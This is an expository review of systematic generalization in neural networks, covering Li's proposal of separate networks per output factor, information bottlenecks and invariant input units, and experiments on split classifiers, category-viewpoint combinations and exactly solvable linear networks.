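# Separate networks for separate factors: modules, bottlenecks and the problem of dividing the input in systematic generalization

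## The problem and the three-part proposal

Systematic generalization is the ability of a learning system to give correct answers on new combinations of familiar things. The usual example is a neural network that learns from pictures of blue rectangles and green triangles and must then name the colour and shape of a blue triangle. Its training pictures included blue shapes and triangles, but no blue triangles. People do this without noticing. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their internal connections until their outputs fit the training examples, often fail at it. Researchers who work on language usually call the ability compositional generalization, and their examples have the same form. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, gives the example that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".

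Most tests of neural networks are easier than tests of systematic generalization. The experimenter sets aside a random part of the examples and checks the network on that part after training. The test pictures are new, but they follow the same distribution as the training pictures, so when there are only a few colours and shapes, every combination in the test has also appeared in training. A systematic test uses combinations that have zero probability in the training distribution.

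In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image datasets. Almost every model was perfect on ordinary test data, but none handled colours, sizes or other values that were missing from training. When every value had appeared in training and only the combination was new, accuracy mostly fell as the test combinations had less in common with the nearest training combinations.

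### A small grid

Suppose each picture contains one figure, in one of three colours and one of three shapes. The colours and shapes form a grid of nine combinations, and the experimenter trains a network on six of them.

| | rectangle | triangle | circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue** | training | held out | training |
| **green** | training | training | held out |
| **red** | held out | training | training |

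A factor is one of the independent ways examples vary. The pictures in the grid have two factors, colour and shape, with three values each. A held-out combination is a set of factor values that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Blue triangles, green circles and red rectangles are the held-out combinations in the grid.

Yuanpeng Li (2022), in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*, puts the requirement formally. The label of a picture is a list of K factor values, y = (y₁, …, y_K), and Y_train is the set of labels that occur in training. A test label y must meet two conditions:

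- y is not in Y_train;
- for every i from 1 to K, some label y′ in Y_train has y′ᵢ = yᵢ.

For the blue triangle, K is 2. The pair (blue, triangle) is absent from training, but blue appears in (blue, rectangle) and triangle appears in (green, triangle). Only task-relevant factors count towards a combination. Camposampiero and colleagues give the example of a coloured block in a room, where the label includes the block's size, shape and colour but not the colours of the floor and walls. A familiar block against a new wall colour is therefore not a new combination.

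The second condition ensures that a held-out cell tests an unseen pairing rather than an unseen value. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) met this condition by choosing training cells so that every value appeared in at least one of them. They trained diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, from scratch on grids of this kind. In one grid, the factors were position and shape, and training covered a quarter of the combinations. The models were 100% accurate on the training combinations. On the held-out ones, they got the position right 97.6% of the time but the shape only 12.9% of the time.

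Real datasets, even large image collections, contain a small fraction of the possible combinations of factor values. Ten factors with ten values each make ten billion combinations. According to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), this sparsity biases models toward memorizing the frequent combinations.

An entangled input is an input in which no part carries just one factor. Images are the standard example. The pixels of a blue triangle carry its colour, and the area they cover carries its shape, so no one can separate the pixels for "triangle" from the pixels for "blue". An input with one field for a colour code and another for a shape code would not be entangled.

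Spurious influence occurs when a network's prediction of one factor depends on another factor that was merely correlated with it in training. Suppose the six training cells in the grid are equally common. A third of all training pictures then contain a triangle, but the blue ones contain only rectangles and circles, in equal numbers. Colour is therefore evidence about shape, and a network can use it without hurting its performance in training. Given a blue triangle, such a network is biased towards predicting "rectangle" or "circle". An ordinary test would not reveal this bias, because colour and shape are associated in the same way in the test pictures.

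### Where the question came from

The cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, as a criticism of connectionism, the attempt to model the mind as a network of simple neuron-like units. They pointed out that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. They explained the difference by proposing that the mind builds both sentences from the same parts, and that each word contributes about the same meaning wherever it appears. Nothing in the design of a connectionist network guarantees such parts, though they granted that a network could implement a symbol system that has them. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization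 without Systematicity*, brought the criticism back to prominence in machine learning with SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". They found that recurrent networks were nearly perfect on a random test split but almost always wrong on new commands built around "jump" when training had included that verb only on its own.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) read the challenge as requiring networks to explain systematicity, not just behave systematically. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences. A lookup table would handle all four, but it wouldn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four and never just three. They therefore dispute Lake and Baroni's 2023 claim to have met the challenge with a specially trained network, and they report that the network also fails to behave systematically.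 Li's proposal, like most machine learning experiments, aims for correct answers on held-out combinations, which is a more modest goal and much easier to measure.

### Li's proposal

In a standard deep network, the outputs for all factors use the same hidden layers, and Li hypothesizes that training tends to reuse what those layers already compute. If colour is easier to learn than shape, for instance, the network learns colour early and then builds its answer about shape partly from functions it learned for colour. Li attributes this reuse to three characteristics of deep learning: many layers, connections that let outputs share those layers, and greedy optimization, which favours whatever reduces the error soonest. Deep learning needs the layers and the greedy optimization, but the sharing seems more dispensable, so Li's proposal targets the sharing.

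Li writes that "one potential solution uses individual networks for output factors". For example, one network would output colour and another would output shape. Each would be a module, a subnetwork with its own parameters that does one part of the task. For entangled inputs, Li adds two measures. A bottleneck on the representations should keep other factors from influencing each network, and dividing the input into "units invariant in training and test", such as words or objects, should keep the networks working on new combinations.

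An input that arrives in separate fields needs neither addition. The designer connects the colour field to the colour network and the shape field to the shape network, so colour cannot influence the answer about shape. A new combination at test time, such as a blue triangle, gives neither network an unfamiliar input, because the colour network has already handled "blue" and the shape network has already handled "triangle".

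When the input is an image, both networks receive all of it, so the shape network can still use colour. Separate parameters don't prevent this. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, makes the same point about modular networks generally and suggests limiting the information that passes through each module. A bottleneck is any limit on how much information a representation can carry. Added noise, a small number of dimensions and discrete codes all impose one.

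In the grid, a representation needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to tell the three equally common shapes apart, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It needs log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits to identify which of the six training cells a picture came from. The extra bit records which of its two training colours the shape appeared in. If the shape network's representation can hold only 1.58 bits and must identify every training shape correctly, it has no room for that extra bit.

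The bottleneck is still not enough, because it only limits what the representation carries on the training pictures, where two different rules can produce the same three-way code. One rule might detect triangles as "three corners" and another as "three corners and not blue". Only the first recognizes a blue triangle, but training contains no blue triangles, so both rules are always right there and nothing in the training data favours the first.

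The division into units addresses this gap. An invariant unit is a piece of the input that the network receives in the same form in training and in test, even when the whole input is new. Words are the clearest example. "Jump" is the same word in familiar and unfamiliar commands, so a module that receives one word at a time stays within what it learned. Li's survey describes a similar advantage of attention mechanisms, which let a network select part of its input, because a smaller input to a module is more likely to lie within the range that training covered. A later theorem in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) makes the idea precise by requiring that every input to every component at test time has already occurred in training, although the input to the whole model has not.

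Objects are a less certain choice of unit than words. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, a 2026 paper on object-centric vision, distinguishes new objects that recombine familiar properties from familiar objects in new configurations. Dividing a scene into objects plainly suits the new configurations, but it helps much less with a lone blue triangle, because that object is itself the new combination. Its colour and shape would still have to be separated within the unit, and Li's paragraph gives no method for that.

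The output can be entangled too. The diffusion models of Sethi and colleagues receive position and shape as separate values and must produce a 64 by 64 pixel image in which no pixel depends on position alone or shape alone. A designer cannot give each output factor its own network, because the factors have no separate outputs. Li suggests an architecture in which each network changes only one factor of the output, such as colour or shape, but leaves open how to build one. Li also argues that entangled outputs are unlikely to avoid the underlying problem, since an entangled output acts like one more layer that all the factors share.

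Li's 2022 paper presents all this in a single paragraph of its discussion section, under the heading of potential solutions. Its experiments vary how many layers two output factors share, so they provide evidence about separate networks. They don't test the combined proposal, because they include neither the proposed kind of bottleneck nor a division of the input into invariant units.

### Ten cases

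Ten cases, some of them older than Li's paragraph, test parts of the proposal or an alternative to it. Four concern modules: Li's own split classifiers, linear networks simple enough to analyse exactly, networks that must learn their own division of labour, and networks that use a module for each step of a visual question or instruction. Two more concern bottlenecks: a model with two noise-limited representations of each word in SCAN, and Li's 2025 theorem.

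Three more cases are about extracting factors or units from a mixed input. Researchers have tried to learn the factors of images without labels, to treat objects as the units of an image, and to divide text into words, subwords or learned chunks. The tenth case keeps a single shared network without any of these measures and increases the combinatorial diversity of the training data, meaning the number of different combinations rather than the number of examples.

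## Splitting a classifier by output factor

If shared layers stop a network from recombining factors, a classifier that predicts two factors should do better on held-out combinations when its two outputs share fewer layers. Two sets of experiments test this by splitting networks at different depths. In both, separate networks did better than shared ones, but in Li's experiments even the separate networks got most held-out combinations wrong. A short calculation gives one reason why.

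### Li's merged inputs

Li makes each example by combining two ordinary ones. In the simplest case, Li averages a small greyscale picture of a garment with a handwritten digit, pixel by pixel. The result might look like a faint shirt over a faint 7, for example, and the network must name both. Garments and digits each have ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, so there are a hundred possible pairs of labels.

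Half of the label pairs occur in training. In these pairs, the first label can be any class, and the second is either the same class or one of the next four, with 0 following 9. When the first label is 7, for example, the second is 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1 in training and 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 in the test. Every class is equally common in training and test, so a network can't fail because some class was rare. The test images are also new.

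Li repeated the experiment with three more image classifiers and three text classifiers. The image classifiers were a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image; ResNet50, a much deeper convolutional network; and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention. They received images of garments averaged with colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of animals and vehicles. The text classifiers were a Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. They received two news items joined end to end and had to name the topic of each.

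Li varies the amount of sharing by picking a layer and duplicating every layer after it. The layers before the split serve both labels, and each branch after the split produces one label. The total depth stays the same, and Li also keeps the number of nodes at each level the same where possible, so that an earlier split doesn't make the network bigger. The split can fall anywhere from the input, which gives two separate networks, to after the last hidden layer, where the branches share every hidden layer.

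Li scores the networks in three ways. Test sample accuracy is the share of test inputs for which both labels are right. Test set accuracy, called the new-pair rate below, is the share of test inputs for which the network predicts any held-out pair, even the wrong one. Random set accuracy is the new-pair rate on inputs made of random pixel values or random words. A network that guessed both labels at random would get both right 1% of the time and have a new-pair rate of 50%.

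The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent, with the separate networks before the slash and the fully shared network after it.

| Network | Both labels right | New-pair rate, test inputs | New-pair rate, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.6 / 9.2 | 47.1 / 10.2 | 36.9 / 7.1 |
| Convolutional | 41.6 / 21.3 | 61.3 / 30.6 | 81.4 / 41.4 |
| ResNet50 | 41.8 / 8.3 | 59.4 / 11.8 | 74.1 / 17.9 |
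| Vision Transformer | 29.3 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 5.6 | 79.2 / 27.9 |
| LSTM, several layers | 26.0 / 21.6 | 41.1 / 29.2 | 16.0 / 5.0 |
| LSTM, one layer | 28.6 / 26.0 | 40.1 / 34.8 | 15.1 / 8.0 |
| Transformer (text) | 28.4 / 22.1 | 48.6 / 33.9 | 45.1 / 16.4 |

Separate networks had the highest accuracy in every row, and accuracy generally fell as Li moved the split later. The advantage was large for images, where the separate ResNets were right five times as often as the shared one. It was small for text, where the one-layer LSTM gained 2.6 points from separation and the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points.

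The random inputs are less informative than the test inputs, because noise has no correct label and a network that gave every noise image the same held-out pair would score 100%. In a variant where one class of the first label appeared in training with only one class of the second label, separate and shared networks both scored 0.0% on random inputs, but the separate networks got 20.9% of the held-out test inputs right, with wide variation between runs, and the shared network got 1.4%. In another variant, Li trained on three quarters of the pairs and held out those in which both labels were 5 or higher. The separate networks were right 33.0% of the time and the shared network 8.3%, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular pattern of held-out pairs.

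The advantage of separate networks nearly vanished on photographs with attribute labels. Li grouped six yes-or-no attributes into two outputs of three, so each output had eight possible values and there were 64 combinations. On three of these datasets, aPY, AwA2 and SUN, the separate networks got both outputs right 2.5%, 1.6% and 1.9% of the time, against 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.1% for the shared network. Guessing at random among the 64 combinations would be right 1.6% of the time. The separate networks were therefore about as good as guessing, and the shared network was worse because it rarely predicted a held-out combination. Separation made the networks more likely to predict new combinations, but it hardly helped them identify the right one.

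### The function-sharing theorem

Li's explanation starts from the regions into which a classifier divides the space of possible inputs. All inputs that get the same pair of labels belong to one region. Suppose that model g divides the space more finely than model f, in the sense that any two inputs with the same answer under g also have the same answer under f:

g(a) = g(b) implies f(a) = f(b), for all inputs a and b.

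The function-sharing assumption is that deep learning is then at least as likely to learn f as g. The rationale is that each extra boundary between regions is another function to learn. If an extra boundary doesn't change the outputs on the training data, a network can reuse the boundaries it already has instead.

From this assumption Li derives two propositions and a theorem.

1. Take a model g that gives some input a combination which it gives to no training input. Build a second model, f, that copies g except on such inputs, where it repeats g's answer to one chosen training example. Model f has fewer regions and the same training answers, so training prefers it. A trained model therefore gives every input an answer that it also gives to some training input.
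2. If the model is right about all its training examples, those answers are the training labels. Every possible input then gets a combination that occurred in training.
3. A held-out combination, by definition, did not occur in training. The model is therefore wrong about every held-out example.

The derivation needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one Li states. Li's assumption allows training to favor f and g equally, but step 1 requires it to favor f. A larger problem is that the assumption doesn't mention layers. Two separate networks also divide the input space into regions by their joint answers, so the theorem, read literally, implies that they should never get a held-out combination right either. It makes more sense to apply the preference only to functions that share layers. Separate networks have no shared functions to reuse, so merging regions of their joint answer doesn't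 reduce what either network has to compute.

Even for shared networks, the theorem's prediction is too strong. It implies zero accuracy on held-out combinations, but the shared networks in the table scored between 3.8% and 26.0%. Their new-pair rate should also be zero, but it was between 5.6% and 34.8% on test inputs. Li accepts that the assumptions may not hold strictly in practice and attributes the results to "soft biases" in the same direction. If so, the theorem explains why the shared networks' new-pair rates are all below the 50% expected from blind choice. It doesn't explain why the bias is so much stronger in a Vision Transformer than in an LSTM.

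The exact prediction did hold in some very small networks. Li trained fully connected networks with two-dimensional inputs and two yes-or-no outputs, so every possible input could be plotted as a point on a plane. Three of the four output combinations occurred in training. In Li's main examples, the networks did not assign the fourth combination to any point on the plane, and in one example this was already true after a single training step. A shallow network did produce the fourth combination, which fits Li's view that depth contributes to the problem. In the larger fully connected and convolutional networks, the difference between shared and separate versions also appeared early in training.

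In Li's example of colour and shape, one factor was easier to learn than the other. Li also gave the network two CIFAR-10 photographs, stacked as extra colour channels, so that both labels were equally hard to learn. Accuracy still fell as sharing increased.

### What a separate network can still learn about the other factor

Function sharing could account for the gap between 9.2% and 41.6% accuracy in the fully connected networks, but not for the 58.4% of test inputs that the separate networks got wrong. Some of these inputs must have been hard to classify. Li avoided averaging two colour photographs because convolutional networks failed to fit even the training data on such inputs, and a photograph averaged with a garment must be hard too. None of Li's three measures covers new images of familiar pairs, so the ordinary error rate on merged inputs is unknown.

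The other possible cause is spurious influence. The network for the second label still receives the first item, and in training the first label always ruled out five of the second label's ten values.

Li's figures give some evidence about which cause was responsible. When a network errs on a held-out pair, its answer is either a familiar pair or a different held-out pair. If it gets one label wrong and all nine wrong values are equally likely, 56% of its mistakes should be familiar pairs, because five of the nine values produce one. If it gets both labels wrong at random, the expected share is 40 out of 81, or 49%. The separate fully connected networks were wrong on 58.4% of test inputs and predicted a familiar pair on 52.9%, so familiar pairs made up 91% of their mistakes. For the other separate networks, the share ranges from 66% (convolutional) to 85% (Vision Transformer). Real mistakes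 aren't spread evenly, since a shirt looks more like a coat than like a sandal, but blurred images alone can't easily explain why the share was above chance in all seven cases.

Probability theory shows why this influence is to be expected. Let x₁ be the evidence in the input about the first label and x₂ the evidence about the second. Li draws the two items independently once the labels are fixed, so by Bayes' rule the best prediction of the second label on the training distribution is

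P(Y₂ = k | X) ∝ p(x₂ | k) · Σⱼ p(x₁ | j) P(j, k).

The factor p(x₂ | k) measures how well the second item fits class k. The sum runs over the possible first labels j, weighting each by how well the first item fits it and how often it occurred with k in training. If the first item clearly belongs to one class, only that class contributes to the sum. For a held-out pair, P(j, k) is zero, so the whole product is zero and the second network gives the correct answer no weight, however well it fits the second item. For averaged pictures, where x₁ and x₂ can't be observed separately, p(x | j, k) replaces the two likelihoods, but a zero P(j, k) has the same effect.

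In the introduction's grid of colours and shapes, the training pictures pair blue with rectangles and circles, green with rectangles and triangles, and red with triangles and circles, all equally often. Suppose a separate shape network receives a slightly blurred blue triangle whose outline fits "triangle" with a likelihood of 0.90, "rectangle" with 0.08 and "circle" with 0.02. On the outline alone, the network should be 90% confident in "triangle". But if the colour is certainly blue, multiplying each likelihood by the shape's frequency among blue training pictures gives zero for "triangle" and leaves "rectangle" and "circle" in the ratio 0.08 to 0.02. The network that is best on the training distribution therefore answers "rectangle" with 80% confidence.

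A little doubt about the colour helps only a little. Let the colour evidence have a likelihood of 0.98 for blue and 0.01 each for green and red. Leaving out the constant 1/6, which is the frequency of each training cell, the products are:

- triangle: 0.90 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.0180
- rectangle: 0.08 × (0.98 + 0.01) = 0.0792
- circle: 0.02 × (0.98 + 0.01) = 0.0198

Dividing each value by the total, 0.1170, gives 15% for "triangle", 68% for "rectangle" and 17% for "circle". The shape network shares no layers with the colour network, but the colour still causes it to misclassify the shape.

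This argument does not apply when every outline is perfectly clear, because a blue triangle then fits no training combination, every product is zero, and the formula gives no answer. Using colour improves a network's training performance only when the shape is in some doubt, as it surely was in many of Li's averaged pictures.

*Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (Li, 2021) illustrates the same limit with a person who holds a fork in the left hand. While the right hand is hidden, the fork is a useful clue to what it holds. Once the right hand is in view and holds a spoon, the fork no longer matters. Li calls this the conditional independence property, meaning that each output depends on nothing else once its own part of the input is given. The property is enough for systematic generalization if each part predicts its own output well. But if the view of the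 right hand is blurred, the fork becomes useful again.

Even with a clear view, training may not find the solution that ignores the fork. Li argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, moves in the steepest direction and so "uses all available and redundant input information", mainly early in training. Giving each output its own representation ensures only that the representation carries at least the information its output needs, so a bottleneck is used to remove the excess.

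The calculation applies to both shared and separate networks, because both have the same best prediction on the training distribution, so it can't explain why separate networks do better. A plausible reason is that a shared network already has features that identify the first item, which it learns for the first label, and it can use them to predict the second label without learning new ones. A separate network for the second label would have to learn its own features for the first item, and would do so only as far as they reduced its error on the second label.

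More general results support this. *The Spurious Composition Problem* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) defines a measure of how much the representation of one component reveals about the components that accompanied it in training. The paper proves that a model can do as well on new combinations as on familiar ones only if this leakage is zero, and that with a leakage of ε the shortfall is at most on the order of √ε. It also proves that ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, leaves some leakage on any realistic compositional training distribution. With a penalty on leakage, models scored 30 to 46 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative on SCAN and three other benchmarks. In the exactly solvable linear networks of *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), input features that don't follow the compositional pattern also prevent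 systematic generalization.

The formula also suggests a different remedy, which is to leave the network as it is and correct for P(j, k) afterwards. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, do something of this kind. They train a classifier to predict several attributes and then adjust it for the change in combinations between training and test. Their model gives each attribute value an energy, a number that reflects how badly the value fits the input, and adds the energies up. Addition makes it possible to work out new combinations from familiar ones. In the grid, for any given picture,

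E(blue, triangle) = E(blue, rectangle) − E(green, rectangle) + E(green, triangle),

and all three combinations on the right occur in training. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their method extends to certain sets of new combinations that familiar ones determine through sums and differences like this. The proof depends on the data having this additive form.

### Category and viewpoint

Merged pictures are an artificial task. *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, instead studies two factors that occur together in every photograph of an object, namely what the object is and the angle from which the camera sees it. For example, suppose a convolutional network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. The question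 is whether it can name both the model and the angle when shown a Thunderbird from the side.

To control the combinations, they built Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of horizontal angle. They also used iLab-2M photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six categories and six angles. Two more sets were made from handwritten digits. In MNIST-Position, "viewpoint" means one of nine places in the image, and in MNIST-Scale it means one of nine sizes.

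Each dataset forms a square grid of category and viewpoint combinations. Madan and colleagues held out one combination from every row and column and trained on some of the rest, with the same number from each row and column. They fixed the number of training images for each dataset at 3,400 for Biased-Cars, 70,000 for iLab-2M and 54,000 for the digits, so training sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

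The basic network was ResNet-18, which is smaller than Li's ResNet50. The shared version had one stack of convolutional layers for both tasks, followed by a few separate layers for each task. In the separate version, the two tasks shared only the input. Three split versions branched after the first, second or third block of layers. The score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is more lenient than Li's requirement that both labels be right for the same image. A network with 90% accuracy on category and 40% on viewpoint would score √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60%.

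On held-out combinations, the separate networks were much more accurate than the shared ones on all four datasets, and accuracy fell steadily as the branches shared more blocks. Madan and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves and don't list the values. The ordering was the same with four other convolutional designs, and accuracy on each individual task was also higher when the task had its own network.

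The separate networks' advantage didn't come from having more neurons. Together they have twice as many as a shared network of the same width, but doubling the shared network's width hardly changed its accuracy on held-out combinations. Madan and colleagues also cut the separate networks to a quarter of their width and made the shared network four times as wide. The separate networks still did much better, with an eighth as many neurons as the shared network. Training the shared layers on one task before adding the other didn't remove the gap either, whichever task came first.

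On new images of familiar combinations, the shared networks did as well as the separate ones or slightly better. This agrees with the long-standing advice in machine learning that related tasks should share layers, because what a network learns for one can help with the other. The result also fills a gap in Li's experiments. Both versions classified these images well, so hard-to-read images can't be the main reason for the shared networks' failures here.

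With the number of images fixed, both versions also improved substantially on held-out cells as the number of training combinations rose, while their accuracy on familiar cells dropped somewhat. To check whether the extra combinations helped merely by bringing the training angles closer to the test angles, Madan and colleagues started with the nearest angles and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on held-out cells still rose. In the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines video *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022), Madan says that this result surprised the team a lot. His co-author Xavier Boix adds that more training images helped only up to a point.

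Part of the gain may come from a weaker association between the factors. Suppose a grid has N viewpoints and each category occurs with c of them, equally often. Knowing the category gives log₂(N/c) bits of information about the viewpoint. In the iLab-2M grid, this is 1 bit when three of the six viewpoints are in training, the same as in Li's main experiment, where five of ten values were possible. With five of the six viewpoints in training, it is 0.26 bits. Using category to predict viewpoint then helps the network less, so it is less likely to learn to do so. The same change would lower accuracy on familiar combinations, where category was a helpful clue. Later work on data diversity adds combinations without splitting the network.

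### Specialized neurons

To explain the difference, Madan and colleagues proposed that a network generalizes to new combinations when some of its neurons respond to category regardless of viewpoint, and others to viewpoint regardless of category. They call this specialization and measured it for each neuron in the last convolutional layer.

The measurement begins with a table of the neuron's average activity for each combination of category and viewpoint, rescaled so that the lowest entry is 0 and the highest is 1. An invented neuron with three car models and three viewpoints might look like this:

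| | front | diagonal | side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thunderbird** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Lancer** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **third model** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest average, here the Thunderbird. Its selectivity for category compares that row's average, â, with the average of all other entries, ā:

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā) = (0.90 − 0.15) / (0.90 + 0.15) = 0.71.

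Its invariance to viewpoint is 1 minus the range of activity within the preferred row:

I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.80.

The same steps with rows and columns exchanged give a viewpoint selectivity of 0.18. This is lower than the category selectivity of 0.71, so the neuron counts as a category neuron. Its specialization score is the geometric mean of its category selectivity and viewpoint invariance, √(0.71 × 0.80), or about 0.76. For a viewpoint neuron, the score combines viewpoint selectivity with category invariance.

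Suppose the neuron's activity for the Thunderbird's side view were 0.0 instead of 0.8. The neuron would still be fairly selective for the Thunderbird, at 0.62, but its invariance and specialization score would both be 0. A neuron like this fails when the Thunderbird's side view is the held-out combination.

In the separate networks, all the neurons in the measured layer specialized in their own branch's task. The shared networks also specialized to some extent, with about half the neurons becoming category neurons and half viewpoint neurons, but their specialization scores were lower. Specialization scores and accuracy on held-out combinations both rose with the number of training combinations. The differences were larger in invariance than in selectivity. Madan and colleagues suggest that a separate branch specializes more easily because it doesn't have to preserve features for the other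 task.

They describe this evidence as correlational, and the correlation partly follows from how the score is defined. The activity table covers every combination, including the held-out ones. A neuron that stops responding to its preferred category in a held-out combination loses invariance by definition, and the same loss of response is likely to cause the wrong answer. The score describes the failure well, but it doesn't establish that low specialization causes it. It also examines neurons one at a time, so it could miss a group of neurons that represents a category reliably when no single neuron does.

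One experiment with MNIST-Position changed invariance directly. ResNet-18 ends with a pooling step that averages each feature over the whole image, which makes the result depend less on where the feature occurred. When Madan and colleagues removed that step, accuracy at naming digits in held-out positions fell to the baseline. Good performance on held-out positions therefore depended on pooling, and no comparable built-in operation is available for most other factors, such as the angle of a car.

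## Modules in linear networks whose learning can be solved exactly

The experiments with split classifiers favour separate networks, but they can't show why a given network learns what it does. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Devon Jarvis, Richard Klein, Benjamin Rosman and Andrew Saxe work this out exactly for linear networks, using data that a systematic rule and a memorized table fit equally well. A single network always learns a mixture of the two. Modules prevent this mixing completely only when they divide both the input and the output in exactly the right place.

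### Why linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear step between them. With one hidden layer, it computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of connection strengths. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute.

Adding a second weight matrix to a linear network changes how it learns. Gradient descent changes each matrix by an amount that depends on the other, so learning is slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for the whole course of learning. Their networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, as nonlinear networks often do, and learn strong relations between input and output sooner than weak ones. A nonlinear network followed similar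 curves on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### Data with two routes to the answer

Each dataset in the family that Jarvis and colleagues study has N = 2^(n_x) examples, one for every pattern of n_x features that are each 1 or −1. These features are the compositional part of the input. The non-compositional part is k_x copies of a tag that identifies the example. The tag has one position per example in the dataset, with the value r in the position of the example it identifies and 0 elsewhere. The output consists of n_y of the compositional features and k_y copies of the tag.

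In a small example, n_x = 2 and n_y, k_x, k_y and r all equal 1. The features are colour and shape, and the network outputs the colour and the tag.

| Example | Input: colour, shape | Input: tag | Output: colour | Output: tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue triangle | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| blue rectangle | 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| green triangle | −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
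| green rectangle | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

A network can output the correct colour by copying the colour input, which is the systematic mapping, or by looking it up from the tag. Both methods work perfectly in training, but only copying works for an example whose tag never occurred in training.

Jarvis and colleagues define a network as generalizing systematically if it finds the lower-rank part of the data and learns it separately from the rest. Rank is the number of independent directions in the data, and so the smallest number of examples that can determine a linear mapping. With three features there are eight examples. The full data have rank 8 because of the tags, so a network must see all eight. The three features on their own have rank 3. Three randomly chosen examples are enough to determine their mapping 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five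 are always enough.

### What a single network learns

Let the columns of matrices X and Y be the inputs and outputs of the examples. What the network learns depends on two correlation matrices, Σˣ = XXᵀ/N for the inputs and Σʸˣ = YXᵀ/N for outputs with inputs. In the small dataset, 4Σʸˣ is:

| | colour in | shape in | tag 1 in | tag 2 in | tag 3 in | tag 4 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **colour out** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
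| **tag 1 out** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **tag 2 out** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **tag 3 out** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **tag 4 out** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row shows the difficulty, since the colour output correlates with the tags as well as the colour input. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern (its singular vectors) and has a strength λ.

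| Mode | Input pattern | Output pattern | λ | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour 0.89, tags ±0.22 | colour 0.89, tags ±0.22 | 1.25 | 1 |
| shape | shape 0.89, tags ±0.22 | tags ±0.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| tag (two modes) | tags only | tags only | 0.25 | 1 |

The colour mode mixes the compositional and non-compositional parts on both sides, and the shape mode mixes them on the input side. When the initial weights are small, the network learns each mode separately, and the mode's value π in the network's mapping follows

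π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) · e^(−2λt/τ)].

Here δ is the strength of the mode's input pattern in Σˣ, π₀ is the starting value, and τ is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. The curve is S-shaped and ends at λ/δ. If π₀ is 0.001, the colour mode is half learned after 2.8τ, the shape mode after 5.5τ and the tag modes after 13.8τ. In a network with no hidden layer, the speed depends only on δ, so colour and shape would be learned at the same speed.

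Only the colour mode reaches the colour output, and it brings the tags with it. After training, the network computes the colour as

0.8 × (colour input) + 0.2 × (colour looked up from the tag).

In general the two shares are N/(N + k_x r²) and k_x r²/(N + k_x r²). The second is never zero when the input contains tags, so Jarvis and colleagues conclude that no single network learns a systematic mapping on any dataset in the family. The network could represent such a mapping, but the tags correlate with the colour during training, so gradient descent strengthens their connections too. Four other learning rules changed the speed of learning but led to the same mapping.

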